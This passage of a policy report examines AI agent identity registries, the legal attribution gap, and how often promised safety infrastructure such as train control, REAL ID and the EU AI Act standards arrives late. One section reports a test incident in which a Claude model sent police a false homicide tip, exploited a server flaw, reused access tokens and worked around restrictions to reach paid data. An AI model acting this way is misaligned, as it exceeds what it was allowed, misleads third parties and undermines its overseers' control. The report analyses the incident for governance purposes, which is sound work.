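Kaplan also considers pretraining loss, which measures the model instead of the chips. It describes how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss generally means a stronger model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations does not. But it doesn't reflect what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, and a government would need access to the company's own tests to check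 the loss.

All these measures require the developer to take part, so Plan A would still need someone to find undeclared clusters. Nesov replies to backslashN that the damage depends on how much computing power the dangerous abilities require. He guesses that a model as capable as the first version of Claude Fable 5 would take about 10²⁶ operations even with the latest efficiency improvements. Another commenter concludes from Anthropic's figures only that secret projects are easier than Plan A assumed, so a monitored pause could not last as long.

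## Can an AI agent be traced to someone responsible for it?

A company can usually trace an AI agent it runs if it has given the agent its own credentials. A stranger who receives a message from that agent often can't find out who runs it. Several technical standards let agents identify themselves, but no public registry with legal force appears to connect agents from different companies to someone who must answer for them. Compute monitoring would not fill this gap, because it tracks who trained a model, and thousands of other people may run agents built on that model.

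Such a registry was step 3 in the hypothetical safety case for an agent that writes to strangers. In July 2026, a real agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and 81 days passed before anyone told them.

### A licence plate for software

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, set out the main design. They argue that training agents to behave well is not enough, just as road safety needs traffic lights as well as driving lessons. To show who is behind an agent, they propose three pieces of infrastructure:

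- **Identity binding** checks the legal identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions.
- **Certification** lets someone vouch for a property of the agent, such as which tools it can use or whether it deletes sensitive information afterwards. Other people need a way to verify the certificate, and the issuer needs a way to revoke it.
- **An agent ID** is a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent. It can carry the certificates and the bound identity.

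The ID belongs to a running copy of a model because two customers can give the same model different tools and instructions, and only one of the copies might cause harm. If an agent splits a harmful task among several sub-agents, IDs could also link the sub-agents' activities to the agent that created them.

Chan and colleagues compare identity binding to licence plates and the registries behind them. Anyone can read a plate, but it doesn't show the owner's name. Similarly, a trusted intermediary could hold the identity of an agent's owner and release it only when needed, for example for legal action. Internet providers already do something similar when they share customer information with criminal investigators.

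The comparison with license plates is weaker in two respects. A police officer can see that a car has no plate, but a website can't easily tell that a visitor without an ID is an agent, because human visitors don't have agent IDs either. Agents are also much easier to copy than cars. In *AI Identity*, an April 2026 review of standards, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung point out that hundreds of copies of an agent can run at once and present the same credential.

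### From the first request to the complaint

Suppose a travel company's AI agent malfunctions and makes forty unwanted reservations on a hotel's website, and the hotel wants the travel company to pay. Getting that payment depends on six steps, which are much easier if the agent and the website belong to the same company.

| Step | Inside one company | Between strangers |
|---|---|---|
| The owner registers the agent | The IT department knows the owner and issues a credential | No shared office checks who the owner is |
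| The agent presents its credential | Works | Works if both sides use the same protocol |
| The website checks the credential | The website consults the company's own list | The website can check the signature but may have no reason to trust the issuer |
| The website decides what the agent may do | Company policy settles it | The two sides lack a shared vocabulary for permissions |
| The hotel complains | A manager looks up the owner | No common office has to accept the complaint |
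| The responsible party answers | The company can discipline staff or switch off the agent | The hotel may have to find out who is liable through the courts |

The technical part of the check is well understood. The agent holds a secret key and signs each request, along with the time and a number it uses only once. The website checks the signature with a matching public key. Someone who intercepts a request can't reuse it without the secret key. A valid signature shows who holds the key but not whether the message is true, as with the signed records attached to images.

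The website also needs a reason to believe what the credential says about the owner. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different companies communicate, each agent publishes an "Agent Card" with its name, address and skills. The operator can sign the card, but no independent party checks the information on it. According to Otsuka and colleagues, a malicious operator can publish any card it likes.

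Systems for handling complaints are even less developed. In 2025 Chan and colleagues found that some civil society groups collected reports of AI incidents, but that no mechanism committed governments or industry to respond. A complaints office would also have to filter out false reports, which AI agents can write persuasively.

Once a victim knows which company ran the AI, existing law can sometimes settle who is responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The passenger knew whom to blame because the chatbot was on the airline's website. The hotel in the example, however, has only a credential from a company it may never have heard of.

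### What companies can use today

Otsuka's team rated ten standards, regulations and guidance documents, and judged only one entry, WIMSE/SPIFFE, ready for production. It covers related standards that give short-lived credentials to running programs. SPIFFE's software checks a program before issuing it a credential, for example by confirming which account the program runs under, so a rogue program on the same machine can't get another program's credential just by asking for it. The payments company Block already uses these standards in production.

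Blycha and colleagues list Microsoft's Entra Agent ID among the tools that help companies identify agents and manage them from creation to retirement. Other products are for dealings between companies. Vouched adapts the identity checks that banks run on customers, and HUMAN Security helps websites distinguish authorised agents from malicious bots. But Otsuka and colleagues found that the products on the market use incompatible credentials and rely on different authorities to vouch for them.

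Many companies do not even use the tools that work internally. In a 2026 survey that Otsuka's team cites, only 21.9 percent of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 percent ran them on shared keys. If ten agents share a key, the company cannot tell from its records which of them used it.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used standards for signing in to websites, has proposed methods for agents that act on someone's behalf. In one, the agent's token names both the agent and the user, so a website doesn't mistake the agent for the user. In another, the user receives a request for approval on their phone. Otsuka's team thinks people could not approve requests fast enough for agents that work on their own.

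American standards work was at an earlier stage when the review came out. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper that covers, among other subjects, how to authenticate agents and how to prevent someone from later denying an action, but it does not explain how to build a system that does these things. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an initiative that month to develop standards that would let different companies' systems work together.

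### Who answers for the agent?

No law that Otsuka and colleagues examined creates the registry the hotel needs. They found that no jurisdiction had settled who is liable for autonomous agents, and that the United States had no federal law on AI identity. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, but does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its delegated authority. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency requires organisations to maintain a registry of trusted agents, which appears to mean a separate list for each organisation.

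China comes closest to making AI agents traceable to someone responsible. Its filing system creates an official record of each registered generative AI service offered to the public. But a service can have millions of customers, and the record doesn't identify which customer sent a particular agent.

In November, Blycha and colleagues still found no technical system that could assign legal responsibility for agents across organisations as the agents act. They call this the "legal attribution gap". Current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that permission was legally valid. For example, a junior employee with no authority to buy anything might give an agent a login to the company's purchasing system. The login would work, but the company could still dispute the order.

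A cross-company registry is therefore "only proposed", and step 3 in the invented safety case is false today. Blycha's team has its own proposal, which would register each agent to at least one identified legal person. Software would check the agent's actions against machine-readable legal terms while the agent works, and the registered authority could be revoked.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, doubt that a central registrar could keep up with agents copied and retired at machine speed. In their design, each agent has an identifier based on cryptographic keys and carries proof that a human authorised it for a limited time. Otsuka, in a review, is sceptical of decentralised systems in general, because somebody still has to coordinate which identifiers are valid and which have been revoked. Even with proof that a human was involved, a hotel would still need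 a court that could make that person pay.

### Five gaps in the standards

The April review identifies five problems that no current technology or regulation solves:

- A credential can't show whether an agent is acting on its owner's wishes or on instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page.
- Records of responsibility break down when one agent delegates to another, which delegates to a third.
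- Copies of an agent can share one identity, and an attacker can take over an agent while its credentials remain valid.
- Companies enforce rules on agents that they often can't observe. In the 2026 survey, organisations reported 82 percent confidence in their ability to govern agents but monitored or secured only 47.1 percent of them on average.
- Nobody has established what it would cost to verify large fleets of agents continually.

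Tracing is hardest when agents delegate to other agents. Standard tools can record that a user authorised one agent to use one service, but Otsuka and colleagues write that by the third or fourth agent in a chain, no deployed protocol can prove which human authorised the action. Only 24.4 percent of organisations in the survey reported full visibility into communications between agents. If a complaint has to pass through three organisations, and each independently has a 24.4 percent chance of full visibility, the chance that all three have it is 0.244³, or about 1.5 percent. This is only a rough guide, since partial records may be enough in some cases, but the chance of full visibility falls quickly as more organisations are involved.

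### The false murder tip

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was testing a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. Claude used the form to report having seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description of the killer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

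Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It notified the police on 7 October, CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

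The tip was one of several incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It filed visa forms as well, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It informed each government agency involved and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

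No registry existed, so we can only infer how one would have affected these events. It would probably not have shortened most of the delay, because a complaint starts when somebody notices a problem, and the tip was sitting in a spam folder. For 72 of the 81 days, Anthropic did not know about the tip either. It could have found the tip sooner by monitoring its own logs better. In the remaining nine days, Anthropic knew what its model had done and could look up the police department's contact details without a registry.

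A registry could have helped in other ways. If the agent had carried an ID and the police website had looked for one, it could have rejected the tip or set it aside for checking. If an officer had doubted the tip, they could have used the ID to trace it to Anthropic that day. After Anthropic's announcement, other website owners could have searched their records for the same ID instead of relying on Anthropic to find every affected site. All of this assumes that the rules would have covered agents in internal tests, which a registry of commercial products might leave out.

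An ID would not have made the tip true. A certificate that accurately listed Claude's instructions would have repeated their omission. Credentials can also mislead an investigator if an agent uses somebody else's. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Claude reused access tokens in some of the incidents. If a website identified its visitor by such a token, its operator might blame the token's owner.

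The Philadelphia case also shows a weakness in step 4 of the invented safety case, which assumed that a report would reach the developer within an hour of the first abusive message. Even with a perfect registry, that step fails when the recipient's software hides the message.

### Privacy, gatekeeping and agents that never register

Linking agents to legal identities could expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers. Chan and colleagues accept this and conclude that identity binding will not suit every use. Where it does, the intermediary could keep the name confidential, or confirm only that a real person is responsible for the agent.

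Keeping names confidential does not fully protect privacy. Otsuka and colleagues explain that even if the credential stays hidden, each check can leave a record of when it happened and who asked for it. Together, these records can reveal what an organisation's agents do all day. Investigators need to connect events across agents and over time, but privacy requires keeping those events separate, and the review found no system that does both.

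A registry could also shut out small developers. Large companies can pay staff to manage credentials, but hobbyists and open-source projects often can't. A website that blocks every unregistered agent would therefore exclude some trustworthy developers who can't afford to register. Strict rules can also exclude useful agents inside a company, and employees may then move those agents to channels that nobody monitors. One possible remedy is to require strong credentials only for risky actions. For example, a hotel could let any agent read its prices but require an ID to book a room.

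Certificates can fail even when developers can afford them. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified the privacy policies of websites but often did not check them. A 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A registry that sold agent certificates without checking them could likewise attract less trustworthy developers.

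Unregistered agents are the hardest problem. People can run agents on their own computers, where no company monitors them. Chan's team suggests that websites could offer registered agents faster service, and that people who deal with unregistered ones could report them. Blycha's team goes further and argues that organisations should admit only registered agents. But a website that also serves people has to tell them apart from agents, and the puzzles websites use to detect bots tend to be unreliable. Strict checks would do particular harm to a police tip line, because the police need to hear from witnesses who won't give their names.

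A registry is therefore more useful against mistakes than against fraud. A developer that registers all its own agents could use one to support a claim that victims can trace those agents' errors, but a fraudster can run an unregistered agent and let it pass as a person.

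## How often does promised safety infrastructure arrive, and how late?

No government appears to have set a date for a public registry of AI agents. Governments have set dates for plenty of other safety infrastructure, but nobody seems to have published the share that was working by the promised date. The nearest evidence suggests that on-time arrival is uncommon. US agencies missed more than half of the dated deadlines that Congress gave them over two decades. American railroads were required to install a system that stops trains automatically, and they finished it five years after the first deadline. Anyone who had relied on that deadline would have been wrong only for those five years.

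### What the largest project database measures

The best-known data on whether big projects deliver what was promised come from Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher at Oxford. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* describes his database of more than 16,000 projects dating back to 1910, including Olympic Games, nuclear power plants and a space telescope. Dan Gardner, who co-wrote a book about the results with Flyvbjerg, gave the main figures in an interview with Mind Tools (2023). Alexander Budzier, an Oxford colleague, reports nearly the same percentages for a larger set of projects in the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026).

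| Share of projects that finished | Over 16,000 projects (2023) | Over 22,000 projects (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| On budget | Just under half | 50% |
| On budget and on time | 8.5% | 8% |
| On budget, on time and with the promised benefits | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Someone writing a safety case needs to know whether the system will work by a given date, which none of these shares measures, and the budget matters little to them. The 8 percent leaves out projects that were on time but over budget. Since half of all projects went over budget, the share on time could be anywhere from 8 to 58 percent. It is probably nearer the bottom of that range, because delays usually cost money.

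The database is also a poor guide to how often projects are never finished. According to *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database* (Välilä, 2024), the researchers compare the forecast construction cost with the cost at completion, and the forecast demand with demand in the first year of operation. Neither comparison is possible for a project that is never finished.

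These data measure a road's benefit by its traffic. If planners expected 10,000 vehicles a day and 7,000 came, the ratio of actual to expected demand is 0.7. Välilä shows that this ratio can represent a project's whole life only under restrictive conditions, the simplest being that demand stays at its first-year level. Safety networks are unlikely to meet that condition. NHTSA expected V2V radios to save few lives until most cars had them, so first-year benefits would have been of little use for predicting later ones.

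A project that misses its targets can still be worthwhile. In Välilä's simulations, projects with overruns and shortfalls as large as those in the database could still leave society better off. Budzier's example is the Sydney Opera House, which was very late and far over budget but is now one of the best-known buildings in the world. A dependency can also arrive and then disappear. Budzier describes a German supermarket company that spent half a billion euros on an accounting system. It went live on time and won awards, but a new chief executive scrapped it fifteen months later.

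Budzier's research gives a reason to distrust the claim that AI infrastructure projects have little in common with opera houses and railways. The strongest warning sign of a large overrun was that people on the project had started calling it unique, because they then stopped learning from earlier projects. Agent registries and label detectors are also mostly software, which has its own record of extreme overruns. According to strategy+business, 18 percent of the IT projects in Flyvbjerg's data exceeded their budgets by more than half, and those projects overran by an average of 447 percent.

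### Deadlines that Congress set

American law offers a closer comparison, because Congress regularly sets deadlines for agencies. R Street (2018), a libertarian think tank, collected these deadlines for the years 1995 to 2014. Agencies missed about 1,400 of the 2,684 deadlines with specific dates, according to R Street's *Regulation deadlines created by Congress are meaningless, report says*, so they met about 48 percent. When a court set the deadline, they met nearly 80 percent. The article also reports that Congress had no system for tracking how many deadlines it had given agencies or what became of them, which helps explain why no base rate exists for safety infrastructure.

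Car safety has a worse record. Between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered NHTSA to issue 22 rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process*. By 2022 the agency had issued six, all late. This count is better evidence than most lists of delayed projects because it covers every rule ordered in the period, rather than rules picked for being late.

These figures cover only rules, and a rule is an early step towards a working system. Even if NHTSA had issued its V2V rule, most cars on the road would have lacked radios for years afterwards. Infrastructure that depends on a rule will usually be late if the rule is late, and it can be late for other reasons too. The 48 percent figure is therefore probably too optimistic for finished systems.

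### Four systems and their first dates

A small set of cases can address the question more directly, provided the rule for choosing them is set before the outcomes are examined. A case qualifies if a government ordered or formally proposed a safety system that needed many separate organisations to act, and gave a date by which it should be operating. The first such date must have passed, and official or scholarly documents must confirm it. Delay is measured from that date, even if the deadline was later extended.

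| System | First promised date | Actual date | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive train control (US) | 31 December 2015 | 29 December 2020 | 5 years | Late |
| REAL ID identity documents (US) | 2008 | 7 May 2025 at the earliest | At least 17 years | Late |
| V2V radios in all new light vehicles (US) | 2023 | None | None | Never: withdrawn in November 2023 |
| Duties for high-risk AI systems (EU) | 2 August 2026 | Now due from 2 December 2027 | At least 16 months | Postponed |

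REAL ID has the longest delay. A 2005 law requires federal agencies to eventually refuse state identity documents that don't meet federal standards. The law review article *Compelling Compliance* (2024) notes that the enforcement date at the time, 7 May 2025, was 17 years after the first deadline, and treats the case as an example of a common practice.

None of the four systems arrived by its first date. To put a 95 percent interval around that share, suppose that each system has the same chance q of being on time. The chance that all four miss their dates is

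(1 − q)⁴

which falls to 2.5 percent when q is about 0.60. The interval therefore runs from 0 to 60 percent. Two of the four, or 50 percent, arrived at all, with an interval from 7 to 93 percent. That counts REAL ID as having arrived on its 2025 date. If too few travellers had compliant documents for the system to do its job, the share is one in four, with an interval from 1 to 81 percent.

These shares are an original calculation from a small, hand-picked sample. The intervals are so wide that slightly more than half of such systems could arrive on time. The true uncertainty is even larger, because the intervals are calculated as if the cases were drawn at random, and they were not.

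### Successes that nobody remembers

A different choice of cases could easily have changed the result. Aircraft in American airspace now broadcast their positions through a system called ADS-B, and new European cars carry eCall, which phones the emergency services after a serious crash. But the United States still does not scan every shipping container bound for its ports, although Congress once ordered it to, and it has no permanent repository for nuclear waste. Suppose we add these four cases, generously assuming that ADS-B and eCall both met their first target dates and counting the other two as never having arrived. The share of systems that arrived on time would then rise from zero to two of eight (25 percent, with an interval from 3 to 65 percent), and four of eight would have arrived at all (50 percent, from 16 to 84 percent).

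Successes like these are easy to leave out. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), Flyvbjerg observes that it is far easier to produce long lists of failed projects than of successful ones. Failed systems attract more attention from auditors, journalists and law professors than working ones do, and few train passengers think about the equipment that would stop their train if the driver passed a signal. But failures can go unrecorded too, for example when a ministry proposes a system and quietly drops it, so the bias does not all run in one direction.

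Unfinished systems also complicate the count, because some of them will arrive after it. NHTSA (2024) reported that by December 2024 it had completed 17 of the 21 rules required by the 2012 transport law, 17 of 25 from the next law in 2015 and 4 of 11 from the one after that in 2021, or 81, 68 and 36 percent. The agency counts its mandates differently from the Congressional Research Service, so the two sets of figures don't form a single trend. Still, within NHTSA's figures, the share completed was larger for older laws. A count taken soon after the mandates were issued would have understated how many rules the agency eventually completed.

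Infrastructure that arrives late only partly helps a safety case. If a system starts work in 2026 relying on infrastructure due in 2027, it is exposed to the risk throughout any delay, even if the infrastructure arrives in 2032 and works perfectly. The four cases are less discouraging about whether promised infrastructure eventually arrives than about whether it arrives by the time the safety case needs it.

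The table also mixes orders with a proposal. V2V is the only one of the four that never became binding and the only one that no longer has a date. That fits the common-sense view that an order is more reliable than a proposal, although even a law is not enough, since the waste repository is still missing despite one.

### Five years for train control

Positive train control automatically slows or stops a train when the crew is not running it safely, which can prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, and movements through a switch in the wrong position. American accident investigators asked for a study of automatic train control in 1970, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Railroads Successfully Implement Positive Train Control Technology Two Days Before Extended Deadline*. Congress did not require the technology until 2008, after a commuter train crash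 at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people.

The law gave railroads until the end of 2015. That September, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published an earlier *Positive Train Control* review covering 29 railroads. Twenty expected to finish one to five years late, and three could not give a date. Congress then moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with a possible extension to 2020.

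GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2020) found that only four of 42 railroads had finished implementing positive train control by the end of 2018, and nearly all the others received the extension. No more finished in 2019, which left one year before the final deadline, and 24 of the 42 stayed in the same stage of the work for the last nine months of 2019. In February 2020 the regulator listed eight railroads as at risk of missing the final deadline.

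Every railroad then finished in time. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December that the system was working on all 57,536 miles of track that required it. Extrapolating from the number of finished railroads would have given a badly wrong forecast, because that number left out a great deal of partial progress. By the end of 2019, more than three-quarters of the railroads had reached the last two stages, in which they ran equipped trains in normal service and tested them with other companies' equipment.

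The last stage explains why so many railroads finished together. American railroads often run trains on each other's track, and a railroad could not finish until the locomotives of its tenants, the other companies using its track, responded correctly to its system. At the end of 2019, work had begun on more than 98 percent of railroad-tenant pairings, but only 17 of the 31 railroads that needed their systems to work with tenants' trains had achieved this with even one tenant. When infrastructure has many owners, the stage each owner has reached is a better guide to when the whole will be ready than the number of owners who have finished.

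The railroads finished the work two days before the last deadline and five years after the first. The Federal Railroad Administration described it as complete before the statutory deadline, which is true only of the last one. Someone writing a safety argument in 2010 for trains running in 2016 could have relied only on the first deadline, because the others had not yet been set.

The delay mattered for safety. In 2018 the National Transportation Safety Board said that train control could have prevented 22 accidents it had investigated since the law was passed in 2008. Some of those accidents may have happened before the system was due.

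Train control also had fairly favourable conditions. The railroads had a legal duty to install it, the regulator knew exactly which companies had to act, and the federal government provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans. No such duty exists for a registry that connects AI agents to the people responsible for them, and nobody knows how many developers would have to take part.

### Europe's late AI standards

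The European Union's AI Act was supposed to impose most of its duties on "high-risk" AI systems from 2 August 2026. A system counts as high-risk because of its purpose, as with some biometric systems, or because it is part of a product that already has to meet safety rules. The company that supplies such a system can follow harmonised standards, which are detailed technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and is then presumed to comply. The law therefore depended on the standards bodies, because its duties would be hard to meet without those documents.

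The standards were late from the beginning. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation for national officials, gives April 2025 as the original deadline and August 2026 as the second. Even if the standards had arrived by the second deadline, companies would have had no time to apply them before the duties began. The same presentation projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026. It also called them "the first of their kind", which may well be true but is close to a warning sign Budzier lists.

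In October 2025 the two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, agreed on emergency measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, 15 months after the original deadline. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and checks its own work on AI systems (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The planned set also covers risk management, cybersecurity and how to assess whether a system complies, so it is still far from complete.

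The European Union postponed the duties through an amending regulation that took effect in late July 2026, less than a week before they would have begun. Systems that are high-risk because of their purpose now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. In the regulation, lawmakers attributed the delay to late standards and guidance, and to member states that had been slow to set up the national authorities that would supervise companies. A safety case that relied on European supervision of high-risk AI from August 2026 would have lost that support with a few days' notice.

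The Commission had proposed a different way to handle the missing standards. The duties would have applied six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards and other tools were available, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates. A conditional start keeps companies from having duties before there is an agreed way to meet them, but outsiders can't know when protection will begin. A fixed date is easier to plan around but doesn't make the standards arrive sooner. The regulation adds another promise about infrastructure by directing the Commission to make sure the supporting measures are ready in time.

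The duties will also not cover every high-risk system when they begin. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the deadline, it may generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. An author who wants to rely on the duties in 2028 will have to check whether they apply to the particular system.

Although parts of the AI Act slipped, the duty to notify the Commission about very large training runs began on schedule in August 2025. A developer can send a notification without waiting for a standards body to finish a document.

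### A review programme that never began

A second recent case is AV STEP, a voluntary national programme for automated vehicles that NHTSA proposed on 15 January 2025. Participating companies would have reported to the agency regularly and after certain events, and their applications would have included independent assessments of how they manage safety. In return, they could have received exemptions from some vehicle standards. The proposal, which NHTSA (2024) had released the month before, specifically mentioned companies' safety cases.

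NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, after 17 months, and the programme never admitted a company. The proposal set no date by which the programme had to be working, so it doesn't belong in the table of four. The agency had wanted to oversee a large share of automated driving, but concluded from the comments that there would be "sparse participation", according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The main carmakers' association had warned that the burden of reporting would probably outweigh the programme's benefits for most applicants. The National Safety Council wanted the programme to be compulsory. Others objected to the independent assessors, or disagreed about how much the federal government should leave to the states.

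The withdrawal ended the prospect of a federal programme in which the regulator would see the results of outside reviews, though developers could still hire independent assessors. A developer whose safety case relied on that programme in early 2025 would have made the same mistake as one whose safety case relied on V2V radios in 2018.

NHTSA says it has since started developing performance standards for automated vehicles, which it calls the first of their kind in the world, and updating its safety guidance for their developers. Companies can plan for both, but no safety case can use compliance with the standards as evidence until the agency finishes them.

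## Why does some shared infrastructure spread while other infrastructure stalls?

A legal deadline is only one reason people adopt shared infrastructure. Much of the internet's security infrastructure spread with little help from the law, while some has stayed rare for decades, even though almost everyone would be safer if it were universal. The difference is often whether the infrastructure is worth having before anyone else has it. If it isn't, somebody has to pay the early users or make them join.

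### Why nobody goes first

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, assume that people adopt a technology once its benefit to them exceeds its cost, and that the benefit grows as others adopt it. In a simplified version of their model, a company joins when

b + s × x > c

where b is the benefit of being the only user, s is the extra benefit if every other company joins, x is the share of other companies already using the system, and c is the cost of joining.

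Suppose there are 100 companies, with b = 2, s = 20 and c = 10.

| Other companies already using it | Benefit to the next company | Cost | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 10 | No |
| 30% | 8 | 10 | No |
| 50% | 12 | 10 | Yes |
| 100% | 22 | 10 | Yes |

If all 100 companies joined, each would be 12 better off, or 1,200 in total. But the first to join would pay 10 for a benefit of 2, so none does. Once more than 40 percent have joined, others join without any encouragement.

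If a law compels 50 of the companies to join, the other 50 join too, because the system is then worth 12 to each of them. If the law covers only 30, nobody else joins, and those 30 each lose about 2. A subsidy can also work. If a government pays 9 to each of the first 40 companies, it spends 360, and the remaining 60 then join at their own expense.

Companies can also agree to adopt new infrastructure together. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) describes World IPv6 Launch, in which the Internet Society, a non-profit, persuaded competing companies to switch to a newer internet addressing system at about the same time. Any company that switched alone risked breaking its service for some customers and losing them to competitors.

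The model assumes that companies react only to those that have already joined. Ozment and Schechter discuss an older model, by the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, in which companies anticipate each other's decisions. They adopt the better technology whenever they all know that everyone would gain, so only uncertainty about the others holds them back. A credible announcement could then increase adoption before any rule takes effect.

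### Crash recorders that work in a single car

An event data recorder stores technical data about a car from the few seconds before and during a crash. In 2006 NHTSA decided not to require recorders and instead set a standard for carmakers that chose to fit them. About 92 percent of light vehicles from model year 2010 had some recording ability. The agency proposed a mandate in December 2012 because it expected the other 8 percent to remain without recorders.

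In February 2019, NHTSA withdrew its proposal to require event data recorders because nearly every new car already had one. According to its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Event Data Recorders* (2019), 99.6 percent of new light vehicles from model year 2017 had recorders that met the agency's standard. NHTSA also withdrew its proposal to require V2V radios, at a time when hardly any new cars had them, so the withdrawal of a proposed mandate doesn't show whether the equipment spread.

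NHTSA does not explain why carmakers fitted the recorders. One likely reason is that investigators can use the data from a crashed car even if no other car has a recorder, so the pair formula that explains why V2V radios are nearly useless at first doesn't apply to recorders. A carmaker can also use the data to learn how its airbags performed or to defend itself in court. In the model's terms, b probably exceeded c. The threat of a mandate may still have persuaded the last few carmakers, so the case doesn't show that regulation was irrelevant.

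Internet protocols, the shared rules that let computers communicate, show a similar pattern. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) concludes that a new protocol does best if it meets a real need and helps early users before the rest of the internet supports it, and that technical quality matters much less. WEP, the first encryption for Wi-Fi, was badly flawed but spread widely because the owner of a wireless network could turn it on without waiting for anyone else. Inter-domain multicast, a way to send one stream to many receivers across different networks, did not spread. Every router along the way had to support it, and network operators bore much of the cost while application makers got most of the benefit.

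Thaler and Aboba chose their cases to illustrate these factors, so the cases are weak evidence of how often the factors decide the outcome. WEP is also a warning for safety cases, since infrastructure can reach nearly everyone and still not protect them.

### How browsers pushed websites to encrypt

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. It also lets the browser check that it has reached the right site, using a certificate issued by a company called a certificate authority. In 2006 Ozment and Schechter reported fewer than 300,000 certificates, when .com alone had 40 million registered names. A certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, but this partial mandate did not bring the web to the point where adoption would keep growing on its own.

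Chrome, Google's browser, used HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, for roughly 30 to 45 percent of page visits in 2015 and 95 to 99 percent by about 2020, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). It helped that the certificates sites need for HTTPS became widely available for free from about 2016. Browsers also pressed sites to switch, and from July 2018 Chrome labelled every unencrypted page "Not Secure". Much of the growth came before that label, so browser pressure was probably only part of the cause.

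HTTPS adoption then levelled off. Thompson and colleagues write that many of the remaining sites could switch without much trouble, but nobody had got round to it. In October 2026 Chrome began asking all users for permission by default before opening an unencrypted public site.

Chrome could hardly have introduced warnings before insecure connections ten years earlier. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that when unencrypted pages were common, a label was the strongest warning a browser could give without spoiling the web for its users. If half of all pages had triggered a warning that users had to answer, many people would have switched browsers. In a trial with the new setting, the median user saw less than one warning a week. A gatekeeper, a company that others have to satisfy to reach their customers, can therefore demand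 more as adoption rises.

Gatekeepers can also move much faster than regulators. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, gives websites until 15 March 2027 to replace certificates that depend on one type of certificate authority key. After that date, Google plans to have Chrome show a full-page warning to visitors to sites that still use them. The change is part of a move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

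Chrome used the same power over the certificate authorities. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Certificate Transparency is a response to this kind of attack. Authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs, where website owners can look for any they didn't request. Chrome required logging for certificates issued after 30 April 2018. If an authority refused, its certificates would cause warnings in the world's most popular browser. The system also needed relatively few organisations to act, because the authorities could log certificates on behalf of millions of websites.

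### Signed addresses that mostly protect other people

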